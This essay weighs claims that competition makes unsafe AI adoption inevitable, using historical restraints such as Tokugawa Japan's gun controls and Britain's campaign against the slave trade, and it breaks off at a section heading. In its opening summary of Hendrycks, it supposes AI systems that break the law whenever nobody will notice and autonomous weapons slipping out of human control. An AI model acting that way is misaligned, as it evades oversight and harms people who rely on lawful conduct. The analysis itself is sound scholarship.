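# Can societies restrain competition? The historical evidence and its bearing on AI

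## The claim that competition decides, and how history can test it

Firms compete for customers and states compete for security, and practices that help them win tend to spread. When one mill finds a cheaper way to spin thread, its rivals copy it or close. This tendency is called selection pressure, and it operates whether or not anyone likes the practice that spreads.

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect selection pressure to determine how people use the technology. On this view, a company that keeps a human in charge of every decision, or an army that tests a weapon for another year, will lose to a rival that does not. Eventually every remaining competitor will use AI in ways that are unsafe or that erode things people care about, whatever anyone prefers.

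That is a claim about competition as much as about AI, and history bears on it because governments have sometimes adopted restraints, which are rules or agreements by which a society gives up a practice that would help it compete. Some of these restraints held and others broke down. Tokugawa Japan controlled firearms, and Britain campaigned against the Atlantic slave trade. Trading rivals accepted rules on working hours and poisonous matches. The United States curbed child labour, and the naval powers limited their fleets by treaty between 1922 and 1936. Later agreements covered nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy ozone.

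### Three versions of the argument

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) gives an early version of this claim, set in a very remote future where people can copy their minds onto computers. Some copies hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software. They get more done than the copies that insist on doing their own arithmetic and making their own decisions, and they gradually come to own everything. In the end there may be great wealth and clever machinery but nobody conscious to enjoy it. In a milder variant, the workers stay conscious but spend every hour on drudgery, because humour, friendship and sport no longer help them compete.

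Bostrom's next argument does not depend on uploaded minds. A single country could control what evolves inside its borders by taxing the efficient drudges and subsidising everyone else. But selection also acts between countries. Unless those policies happen to maximise output, countries that care only about output will grow faster, and the gentler country will shrink, disappear or abandon its policy. Leaders who foresee losing may cut back before any rival arrives. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control this process. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included the means of its own enforcement. Bostrom did not claim to know that the bleak course is the default one, and warned that a singleton might make an oppressive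 regime global and permanent.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI systems that companies and armies might buy. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and sell more of those that perform well. Suppose one firm tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its own to break it only when nobody will notice. The rival's system has more options and will generally make more money, so other firms copy it.

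Hendrycks points to the history of game-playing programs as evidence that this has begun. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that a person could read. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games. It was much stronger and could learn other games too, but its reasoning was far harder to inspect. Developers certainly gave up transparency for performance. It is less clear that competition made them do it, because a laboratory with no rivals would also have wanted the better program.

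Hendrycks's wartime example is more telling. Leaders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy does not carries a 100% chance of losing the war. They may rationally take the 10% risk, and so may the enemy. But defeat is certain only if the enemy goes ahead, so neither side would face it if both could hold back together. Hendrycks accordingly ends by calling for cooperation between nations and between companies, citing arms treaties as evidence that rivals can limit a shared danger. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology in general, because they fear attack or coercion by other countries.

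Neither Bostrom nor Hendrycks thinks the outcome is fixed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, very nearly do. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor regardless. (They were writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. This is worth knowing, though it does not make them wrong.)

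Part of the case that competition decides is that inventions appear once the groundwork is ready, whoever is around. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, currency, street grids and a professional army in a civilisation that had developed apart from theirs for over 10,000 years. These cases are good evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little, but weaker evidence about deliberate restraint, since nobody was trying to prevent the discovery of, for example, Hall and Héroult's way of smelting aluminium.

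Barnett and his co-authors also consider two apparent examples of successful restraint, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because it had substitutes, meaning other ways to get most of the same benefit, such as coal, oil, gas and dams. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit them. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They also cite controls that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years.

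The inevitability claim remains after these replies. Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail where it gives "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages to those who adopt it". They concede that delay or regulation may be possible, but maintain that societies cannot forgo such a technology altogether.

### What would count against the claim

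In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago objects that the essay's thesis narrows halfway through, from technologies in general to only those that confer a decisive advantage. Worse, Drago argues, nothing could refute the thesis, since any technology that spread would count as decisive and any that people gave up would not.

A historian can avoid circular reasoning by estimating how quick, large and irreplaceable an advantage was from what people knew at the time, before looking at how things turned out. A proper counterexample would be a practice that people could have adopted but left alone for a long time, even though it offered a fast, large gain and had no good substitute. Finding one would seriously weaken the inevitability claim, but finding only restraints on slow, small or replaceable advantages would not.

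Drago also objects that people can create substitutes on purpose. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments and investors funded it until it could. So a technology with no substitute in one decade may have one in the next, and a restraint that gives people time to develop a substitute may be worth more than it looks.

Two features of the claim limit how far past cases can refute it. First, it concerns developing a technology, whereas a cap on fleets or working hours limits how far people use something they already have. Such a cap can't refute the claim as Barnett and his co-authors state it, though it does bear on the wider argument of Bostrom and Hendrycks, in which any scruple that requires a sacrifice is a handicap. Second, the concession about delay has no time limit, so a ban that collapses after two centuries counts as a mere delay, just as one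 that collapses after a year does. Counting them this way will do little to support the theory if most of the delays turn out to be long.

### Farming, and three conditions that could stop the pressure

The rise of farming is probably the best example of competition producing an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

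Assadi calls this only a plausible reading of the evidence. Stone Age people also had no means of coordinating across a continent, so they could not have resisted on the necessary scale. Farming therefore shows what selection pressure does without organised opposition, but not what happens when governments try to restrain it, alone or by treaty.

Assadi calls a future of this kind an "evolutionary future", meaning one that competition shapes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The bad case is "value erosion", a term Assadi credits to Allan Dafoe, in which people gradually lose things they care about because keeping them makes it harder to compete.

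Any of three conditions could in principle prevent this. The first is a world government, which could ban an advantageous practice because it would have no outside rival to fear. No such government has ever existed, so the only historical tests are smaller cases in which one government rules competing provinces or states.

Strong multilateral coordination means that the competitors police themselves. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, did this in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day. No outside authority enforced these rules. Presumably, anyone who took the wrong spot was soon found by the fisher whose turn it was. Assadi's larger example is the international campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

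Strong defensive advantage differs from the others because it doesn't require agreement with anyone. If attackers cannot reach or defeat a society, it can survive however inefficient it is. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, may have kept their way of life for so long because farmers had no ships that could get there.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all of them are missing, then:

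P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts these at, say, 80%, 50% and 70% has to accept at least a 28% chance of an evolutionary future. Lowering that minimum to 1% takes great confidence in one of the conditions, or a good deal of confidence in all of them. But the bound assumes that competition must win wherever the three conditions are absent, which is more or less the point in dispute. It is also unclear how strong "strong" coordination has to be. An agreement that is occasionally broken, or that lasts only forty years, falls somewhere between strong coordination and none.

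Assadi gives a reason not to rely too heavily on recent history either. Rich modern countries survive despite keeping many practices that seem to make them less competitive. But they live far above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to eliminate the losing practices of any one period. If change slowed and countries lived closer to subsistence, selection might eliminate such practices again.

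### Two mills and a safety rule

An invented example shows why coordination can fail even when every party would gain from it. Upper Mill and Lower Mill spin cotton on the same river. Both follow a rule that workers must stop a machine before cleaning it, which reduces output. While both keep the rule, each makes a profit of £100 a week.

If Upper Mill alone drops the rule, it can undercut Lower Mill and take some of its customers. Upper Mill's profit rises to £130 and Lower Mill's falls to £60. If both drop it, neither can undercut the other. Prices fall, so the saving from dropping the rule goes to the buyers, while each mill loses working days and trained workers to accidents. Each then makes a profit of £80.

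| | Lower Mill keeps the rule | Lower Mill drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Mill keeps the rule | Upper £100, Lower £100 | Upper £60, Lower £130 |
| Upper Mill drops the rule | Upper £130, Lower £60 | Upper £80, Lower £80 |

Upper Mill's owner earns more by dropping the rule whatever Lower Mill does. If Lower Mill keeps the rule, dropping it earns £130 instead of £100, and if Lower Mill drops it, dropping it too earns £80 instead of £60. Lower Mill's owner faces the same choice, so both drop the rule and earn £80 each, when they would have earned £100 each by keeping it. This is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. When rivals reach this result by lowering their standards in turn, each for fear of losing business to the others, it is called a race to the bottom.

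This can happen even if the owners aren't calculating. Suppose Upper Mill's owner keeps the rule on principle and earns £60 a week, but needs £70 to pay the bank. The mill closes. Every owner left in the trade has now dropped the rule, although nobody changed their mind about it. Bostrom makes the same point about the gentler country.

Suppose the two mills sign an agreement and hire an inspector to check that both keep it, which is called verification. The inspector has a one in four chance of catching a breach in the week it happens, and a mill that is caught pays £80. The expected fine is therefore £20, which is less than the £30 a mill gains by cheating on an honest neighbour, so the fine is not enough on its own to deter cheating. If the fine is above £120, each mill does better by keeping the rule, whatever it expects its neighbour to do.

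The smaller fine can still work if the mills expect to be neighbours for a while. Suppose that once the inspector catches Upper Mill cheating, Lower Mill drops the rule too, and both earn £80 a week instead of £100 from then on. With ten weeks to go, getting caught would lose Upper Mill £200, and a one in four chance of that is an expected loss of £50. With the £20 expected fine, cheating costs £70 on average and gains £30. With only one week to go, it costs £25 on average, so Upper Mill cheats.

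In general, a party has reason to comply when

G < p × F + V

where G is the gain from a breach, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, and V the value of the future cooperation that the party can expect to lose by cheating. Detection matters twice, because Lower Mill can't retaliate against a breach it never hears about. If the inspector catches one breach in ten rather than one in four, the cost of cheating with ten weeks to go drops from £70 to £28, and the agreement fails with the same fine and the same future. Lower Mill will notice that it has lost orders, of course, but it can't tell whether its neighbour is cheating or has found a cheap supplier of raw cotton.

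Someone must also be able to collect the fine. A court can do this for two mills in one country, but sovereign states generally have no such court, and a state that has just broken a treaty is unlikely to pay voluntarily. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that parties to environmental treaties should deposit large sums in advance, which they would forfeit if they broke the treaty. In the example, each mill would deposit more than £120 with a bank before the agreement began.

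There may also be a third mill in the next valley that never signed. It can ignore the rule without facing inspection, undercut the two mills that signed, and take their trade. This is leakage, the movement of a restrained activity to places or actors outside the restraint. Defection includes both the third mill's conduct and secret cheating by a signatory, since in each case a mill gains at the expense of those that keep the rule.

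### Rivals who want no agreement

The two mills can solve their problem because both owners prefer £100 to £80. Arms races are often similar, in that each side would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, provided the other did the same. Reaching a deal may be very hard, but neither side wants the bad outcome.

Competition is different in kind when one side would lose by agreeing to restraint. Suppose accidents cost the mills nothing, because injured workers bear the whole loss and are easily replaced. Upper Mill's owner finds this intolerable and keeps the rule anyway, while Lower Mill's owner does not mind the injuries and ignores it. Lower Mill then earns £130 a week, and would earn only £100 if it signed an agreement. Upper Mill could offer it nothing but a bribe to sign. An owner who wanted to possess every mill in the county, whatever the loss in profit,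 would be even harder to deal with.

Such a rival places no value on cooperation, so V in the compliance condition is zero. Only p × F can then make it comply, and somebody has to impose the penalty without its consent, by law, boycott or force. This is why Bostrom's argument leads to a singleton. That solution is frightening because whoever is strong enough to impose the penalty may use that strength for other things. A successful treaty between parties who all wanted relief from competition is therefore poor evidence about rivals who want none.

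### Five questions for each case

The eight cases were chosen because someone attempted a restraint, so they are not a fair sample of history. They can still be informative if we ask the same questions about each one.

1. What advantage did the society give up? This is G, and the inevitability claim stands or falls on how quick and how large it was. The estimate should come from what people believed at the time. If the practice was already on its way out, giving it up proves very little.

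2. What substitutes were there? A good substitute shrinks G, since the society loses only the difference between the two. It also matters whether the substitute existed beforehand or whether the restraint itself prompted someone to develop it, as Drago hopes will happen with AI.

3. Could rivals see a breach? A battleship is harder to hide than a laboratory flask.

4. Who enforced the restraint, and against whom? The enforcer might be a government above the rivals, the rivals themselves, or one dominant power acting on its own account. How it brought in those who had not agreed belongs under this heading, because leakage can ruin a restraint that every signatory is faithfully keeping.

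5. How long did the restraint last, and how did it end? A restraint that collapsed because one party cheated and the rest followed is what the argument from competition predicts. One that ended because a war swept away the whole arrangement is more ambiguous, since the war may have had other causes. And if it lapsed only when the practice had stopped being useful to anyone, competition never beat it at all.

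## Tokugawa Japan's control of firearms

By the middle of the sixteenth century, Japan's feudal lords, called daimyo, had been fighting one another for generations. They adopted guns about as quickly as the argument from competition would predict. In the traditional account, repeated in *Guns in Early Modern Japan* by the ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm on the southern island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two of their matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder, and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Pirates may have brought similar guns from Southeast Asia earlier, as Galindo García notes in *Tools and regalia* (2026). Either way, smiths in three places besides Tanegashima were making matchlocks by 1545.

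Guns helped to decide the wars that followed. Oda Nobunaga, the first of three warlords who unified the country, used them in large numbers to win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes doubts about the famous story that Nobunaga's men fired in rotating ranks. In 1592 the lord of Sendai, in the north, raised 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers for the invasion of Korea. In 1600 the same house fielded 1,200 gunners, more than its spearmen and archers combined. A lord who disdained guns would probably have soon lost his position.

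### Controlling the supply

In 1588 the second unifier, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. Officials collected very few guns, though popular histories often treat this "sword hunt" as the beginning of Japanese gun control. A list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no firearms. Another, from a district near Osaka in 1590, has 26 guns and nearly 3,000 blades. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018), a summary of Japanese scholarship on the subject, explains that the order was mainly meant to separate peasants from samurai, the warrior class, whose swords were the visible sign of their status.

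Tokugawa Ieyasu, the third unifier, won the decisive battle in 1600, became shogun (military ruler) in 1603 and destroyed his last serious rivals in 1615. His family's government, the shogunate, ruled from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1867. It set out to control the supply of guns. In 1607 it made Nagahama, near Kyoto, the authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Smiths there could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to Edo before selling anything. When orders became scarce and smiths began to leave, Ieyasu appointed a magistrate to keep them in place and paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, which left them little reason to sell to anyone else. About 44 families were working on these terms by 1625.

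The shogunate also closed off the foreign supply of weapons by limiting contact with outsiders. By 1639 it had expelled the Portuguese, and it confined Dutch and Chinese traders to small areas of Nagasaki. Lords could no longer easily buy modern weapons from foreign ships.

Controls on villagers came later. A 1657 edict for the region around Edo recognised hunting and scaring animals away from crops as the two main reasons for a peasant to have a gun. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended licensing to the whole country. Each licence was a wooden plaque, and the village as a whole had to keep track of who held one.

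Gunmaking eventually shrank, but slowly. Galindo García gives figures for Sakai, a port near Osaka whose smiths also sold under the shogunate's supervision. They could make about 290 guns a year in the 1620s, and they made 3,883 in 1653. By about 1700, output had fallen to about 500, or to fewer than 50 (the article gives both numbers). Production peaked almost forty years after the last great battle of the civil wars. Demand from licensed farmers and hunters explains part of this, though output was already very high before the edict of 1657.

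### Why a leaky system was enough

The shogunate stood above the competing lords, or daimyo, and could monitor them and punish them severely. From 1635 it made them spend alternate years in Edo and keep their wives and heirs there permanently, effectively as hostages. Travelling with a large retinue and running a second household used up money they might have spent on weapons. Guards on the main roads searched for guns entering Edo and hostages leaving it. After peasants rebelled in the south-west in 1637, the shogunate removed the lord of Karatsu for failing to prevent the uprising.

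Even so, evasion was common. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade at Kunitomo, one of the official centres, and then set up his own gun works. It ran until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*. Villagers bought unregistered guns from local smiths. The shogunate issued a licensing order in 1661 and had to insist on it again in 1675. When its inspectors searched for hidden guns in the early nineteenth century, they mostly offered to register them without punishing anyone.

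Cheating on this scale would have wrecked the agreement between the two mills in the earlier example. Japan's controls survived it because a lord gained so little by breaking them. The domains were no longer at war with each other, so a lord with 500 extra muskets could use them only against the shogun, who had placed loyal lords around the doubtful ones. A neighbour who heard about Sendai's workshop therefore had no urgent reason to build his own.

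No foreign state was in a position to take advantage of Japan's stalled weapons development either. The European states that could best have exploited a gap in weapons were months away by sea. Assadi calls this strong defensive advantage, and Japan had it until steamships and a European and American presence in Asia ended it.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this history famous with a short book, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the Nippon Foundation, Perrin had served in the Korean War and was surprised to learn that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before the Americans did. He wondered why, then, people pictured samurai with swords.

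Perrin argued that Japan "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and return to a more primitive one, as quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*. In his account, the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and did without them for over two hundred years. Perrin attributed much of this to the samurai, who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman from a distance. He took this as evidence that people can control technology, including nuclear weapons.

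Perrin cites an American naval officer who landed on Tanegashima in 1855 and wrote that the islanders "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms", although the Japanese matchlock was named after their island. Perrin also cites very low production figures for Nagahama, but two accounts of those figures differ widely. According to lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the government in 1673 had a standing order for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next, or about 190 a year on average. Galindo García gives the same two numbers as totals for 1625 to 1673, or about eight a year. Neither version describes the whole country, since Sakai was making thousands of guns a year in the 1650s.

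Historians of Japan have mostly rejected the thesis, and their best evidence is the surviving gun registers. Enomoto reports that peasants in parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. In Matsumoto in 1687, peasants had over 1,000 guns and the domain's samurai had 200. The historian David Howell also found guns surprisingly common in villages around Edo. For most of the period, villagers regarded them as farm tools, used against boar and deer but not people.

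Galindo García's figures from gun surveys in three domains show both what villagers owned and what officials took away:

| Domain | Hunting guns | Guns for scaring animals | Self-defence guns | Guns confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | 87 | 439 | 14 | 500 |
| Owari | 1,478 | 1,302 | not given | 3,080 |
| Kishū | 3,983 | 3,011 | not given | 8,013 |

Tokugawa Japan still had many guns. One modern estimate puts the number in circulation at 150,000 to 200,000. But officials did enforce the controls in at least some domains. As the last column shows, they confiscated more guns than they licensed in Owari and Kishū.

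The samurai did not reject guns either. They turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls, and Ieyasu took such pride in his marksmanship that it became a legend. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, describes guns in weddings, funerals, hunts and lords' processions to Edo, and concludes that there was no "reversion to the sword". Japan's rulers evidently did not think guns were for cowards, although a sixteenth-century Jesuit reported that the Japanese did.

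Conrad Totman, a historian who reviewed Perrin's book, had a simpler explanation for the decline: "Guns went out of style because war ended." Peter Lorge, a military historian, agrees that peace made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth partly defends Perrin, arguing that the shogunate put an end to gunmaking on purpose. (lupusyonderboy quotes all three.)

The production figures suggest that peace and government controls both reduced the trade. Sakai was at its busiest in the 1650s, which we would not expect if peace alone had caused the decline. Galindo García dates the steepest falls to the years after the 1657 edict and after Tsunayoshi's national rules, when villagers still wanted guns but struggled to get permission for them. The lord of Sendai had a secret workshop, so he had not lost interest in guns either. But the shogunate could never have run such a loose system while its lords were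 at war. Peace made the lords willing to accept the controls, which then reduced the trade further than peace alone would have done.

Japan restricted gun ownership without ending it, but the restraints on use were stronger. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in quarrels over land and water, on pain of death for the entire village, and some well-armed villages are recorded as backing down for fear of this punishment. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would shoot at the other. Peasants brought guns to protests and fired them as signals. After the rising of 1637, one of the few in which both sides did shoot to kill, the new lord of the area returned the confiscated guns to the villagers within about two years, presumably because they still needed them to protect their crops from boar.

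Of all aspects of firearms in Japan, technical improvement came closest to stopping. The Japanese knew of flintlocks, which use a spark instead of a burning cord, from 1643. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. Smiths at Kunitomo still made some progress, making barrels lighter and adding screws to their locks. But none of their customers would pay for a faster-firing musket, because the government wanted few guns, lords wanted handsome ones, and farmers needed them to scare away deer.

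This makes the case a weaker precedent for nuclear disarmament than Perrin hoped. *A giant step back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, already doubted that a closed feudal country at peace could prove that technology is controllable. Japan also had a central government to impose the controls, while the nuclear powers have no such government above them.

### Rearmament after 1853

Some Japanese writers foresaw the danger. One argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 led a few Japanese gunners to study Western drill. In July 1853, an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay below Edo and demanded that Japan open its ports.

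The shogunate changed course almost at once. Hoya's lecture notes record a plan of 1855 to make 10,000 guns at a new armoury in Edo, and contractors made 8,000 in 1861. Most were copies of a Dutch smoothbore musket that was already going out of date, as Western armies were switching to rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and keep it straight. Hoya cites a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target. At 100 yards, 74.5% of the musket shots and 94.5% of the rifle shots hit. At 400 yards, the figures were 4.5% and 52.5%.

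In 1865 the southern domain of Satsuma held a shooting contest in front of its lord. A master of the matchlock and his best pupils fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away. They usually missed, and the few shots that hit left only faint white marks. Then an eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader, a rifle loaded from the rear, drove every bullet halfway into the metal. The contest clearly showed that the newer rifle offered an immediate and large military advantage.

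The shogunate could not afford to defend the coast alone, so it had to let the domains arm themselves, including some that were old enemies. In 1866 it went to war with one of these, Chōshū. A samurai who watched the fighting described Chōshū soldiers with new breech-loaders and no spears, spread out behind cover. Another domain, Satsuma, bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Together the two domains led the forces that defeated the Tokugawa and their allies in the war of 1868–69, and the new government told the domains to send it only riflemen and artillery. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell 2024) argues that the new weapons and reorganised armies helped to bring about the change of regime, so the war was more than a consequence of the political upheaval.

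### Late defeat or long success?

The end of Japan's firearms controls can easily be read as a victory for competition, and Barnett and his co-authors could fairly cite it as support for their view. The controls lasted while better guns offered nobody in Japan much of an advantage. Once foreign warships changed that, the shogunate began to abandon the controls within about two years. The domains that had rearmed most effectively later overthrew it.

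But 246 years passed between the order of 1607 and Perry's arrival, and generations of Japanese never saw a war between domains. If this was only a delay, most people would gladly accept it, although the controls faced little pressure for most of that time. That they lasted so long is good evidence that a government can keep rivals within its borders from arming against each other, but much weaker evidence that a country can go without a weapon its enemies are about to use.

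Japan also suffered less than one might expect from not developing its firearms. Lorge observes in *Japan and the wars of unification* (2012) that Japan escaped Western colonisation and readily absorbed the technology of the Industrial Revolution. The shogunate fell as Japan caught up, but the country survived, largely because foreign merchants were willing to sell it rifles and no foreign power tried to conquer it before the rifles arrived.

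## Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade

In 1807 Britain's Parliament gave up a profitable slave trade that foreign rivals were free to continue. This was harder than the Tokugawa shoguns' task of restraining lords under their own rule. The law forbade British subjects to trade in slaves, closed the West Indian colonies to new captives and shut British ports to foreign slave ships. Most other countries did not follow as quickly as abolitionists had expected, so Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make them, with little lasting success in the first forty.

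### What Britain gave up

Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade before abolishing it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Royal Museums Greenwich estimates that they carried nearly 400,000 people on about 1,340 voyages in 1791–1800 alone. British colonies made 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and the West Indian crop was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income. Britain's shares of the slave trade and of world sugar production were both still rising when it abolished the trade.

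Foreign planters gained from Britain's withdrawal from the slave trade. Over the next thirty-five years, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in the competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world production was 15 percent. Bostrom's argument predicts something like this for a country that accepts a moral limit its competitors do not. But the 15 percent share reflects both the withdrawal from the trade and Parliament's 1833 vote to free the slaves already in the colonies.

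People knew at the time that abolition would be expensive. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned for it in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Defenders of the trade publicised the likely losses at every stage.

Defenders of the slave trade also appealed to national survival. The historian Petley explains that merchant ships in the West Indian trade supplied trained sailors to the Royal Navy in wartime, which persuaded many people who had no money in sugar. The argument lost much of its force after 1805, when the navy destroyed French and Spanish sea power at Trafalgar. So Britain gave up the trade when no rival could easily have used the resulting advantage to invade.

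### How much did it cost?

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867:

| What Britain lost or spent | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Suppression: naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08 |
| Business in slaves and in goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
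| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to the West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for the British public | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

Only the first two rows are money that the government paid out, and both figures look sound. For the second row, Parliament voted £20 million for the slave owners in 1833, or £333,000 a year over sixty years. Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt imply a national income of about £355 million, so the yearly amount is 0.09 percent of national income. For the first row, Biggar (2024), in an article defending a proposed memorial to the navy's West Africa Squadron, cites the historian David Eltis's estimate that suppression cost at least £250,000 a year, or about 0.07 percent of the same income.

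Nearly everything else in the table is an estimate of business Britain would have done if it had kept the slave trade and slavery. Alan Lester, a historian who opposes the memorial, rightly complains that its supporters quote the total as though the squadron alone had cost 2 percent of GDP. The squadron's costs all fall within the first row, which is less than a thirtieth of the total.

The total also doesn't match the table's rows, which add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference equals the row for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders, but they give no reason in the table.

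A bigger difficulty is that merchants who stopped carrying slaves kept their ships and capital. If they earned nearly as much in some other trade, the country lost only the difference. The compensation was largely a transfer from British taxpayers to British landowners, since most of the planters lived in England. Some of the higher price of sugar came from tariffs that favoured the colonies, and Britain had also applied such tariffs to dozens of other goods for reasons unconnected with slavery. The true economic cost was therefore probably well below 1.78 percent, though nobody could calculate it exactly without knowing what the merchants would have done instead.

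But the table also leaves out deaths and diplomatic disputes. About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials died, mostly of disease. Searches of French ships caused a quarrel in the 1840s that helped to prevent closer relations between Britain and France for several years, and Britain had a war scare with the United States in 1841.

Even at the full 1.78 percent, these losses were slow and bearable. The inevitability claim, as Barnett and his co-authors state it, concerns quick and overwhelming advantages, so this case is not a counterexample to it. The case does count against the broader idea that any country acting on a scruple soon loses out to its competitors. Britain kept up its campaign for sixty years and was still the leading naval power at the end. But it was also rich and fairly safe from attack, so it could act on scruples more freely than most countries can.

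### Treaties, courts and patrols

Parliament could punish British subjects for slave trading, and from 1811 they risked fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Foreign traders were harder to stop. Until 1814 Britain was at war with most of the slave-trading nations, so the navy could stop their ships under the law of war, but it had no such right in peacetime. In *Le Louis*, a test case in 1817, the judge, Sir William Scott, ruled that Britain could not free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states", so the government would need the consent of each country in turn.

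Britain therefore set out to negotiate a network of treaties. The most important provision was a mutual right of search, which let the warships of either country stop merchant ships flying the other's flag. Britain also wanted courts with judges from both countries, and permission to seize ships that were clearly equipped to carry slaves but had none on board. Without that last provision, warships could not seize a slave ship until captives were on board.

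Other governments mostly resisted, because they saw the searches as an attack on their sovereignty or a cover for British control of the seas. Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator, which left the southern route to Brazil open. Kaufmann and Pape describe a long British effort to bribe, cajole and coerce other governments. When Brazil wanted recognition of its independence in 1826, for example, Britain made it promise to outlaw the trade and treat it as piracy.

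Where a treaty existed, enforcement began with naval patrols. Britain kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Eltis, whom Lester quotes, found that the whole campaign used about 15 percent of British warships in commission and nearly 10 percent of the navy's men at its peak in the mid-1840s. Officers earned a bounty for each slave ship they captured.

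The navy then took the ship to a court of mixed commission, such as the one at Sierra Leone or Rio de Janeiro, where judges from the two countries decided whether the seizure was lawful. These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, according to Martinez in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*. At their busiest, they may have dealt with one in five or six ships in the trade. But a ship could escape at this stage too. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the Brazilian campaign, points out that the chance of acquittal depended partly on whether a British or a Brazilian judge heard the case.

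When treaties failed, Britain sometimes used force that no treaty allowed. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and protected its officers from being sued for doing so. Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty three years later. In 1840 Captain Denman went further, blockading the slaving station at Gallinas in West Africa, burning its slave pens and freeing 800 people. One of the traders sued him for the damage. Denman won, but the case took six years, and in the meantime the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids.

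### Changing flags

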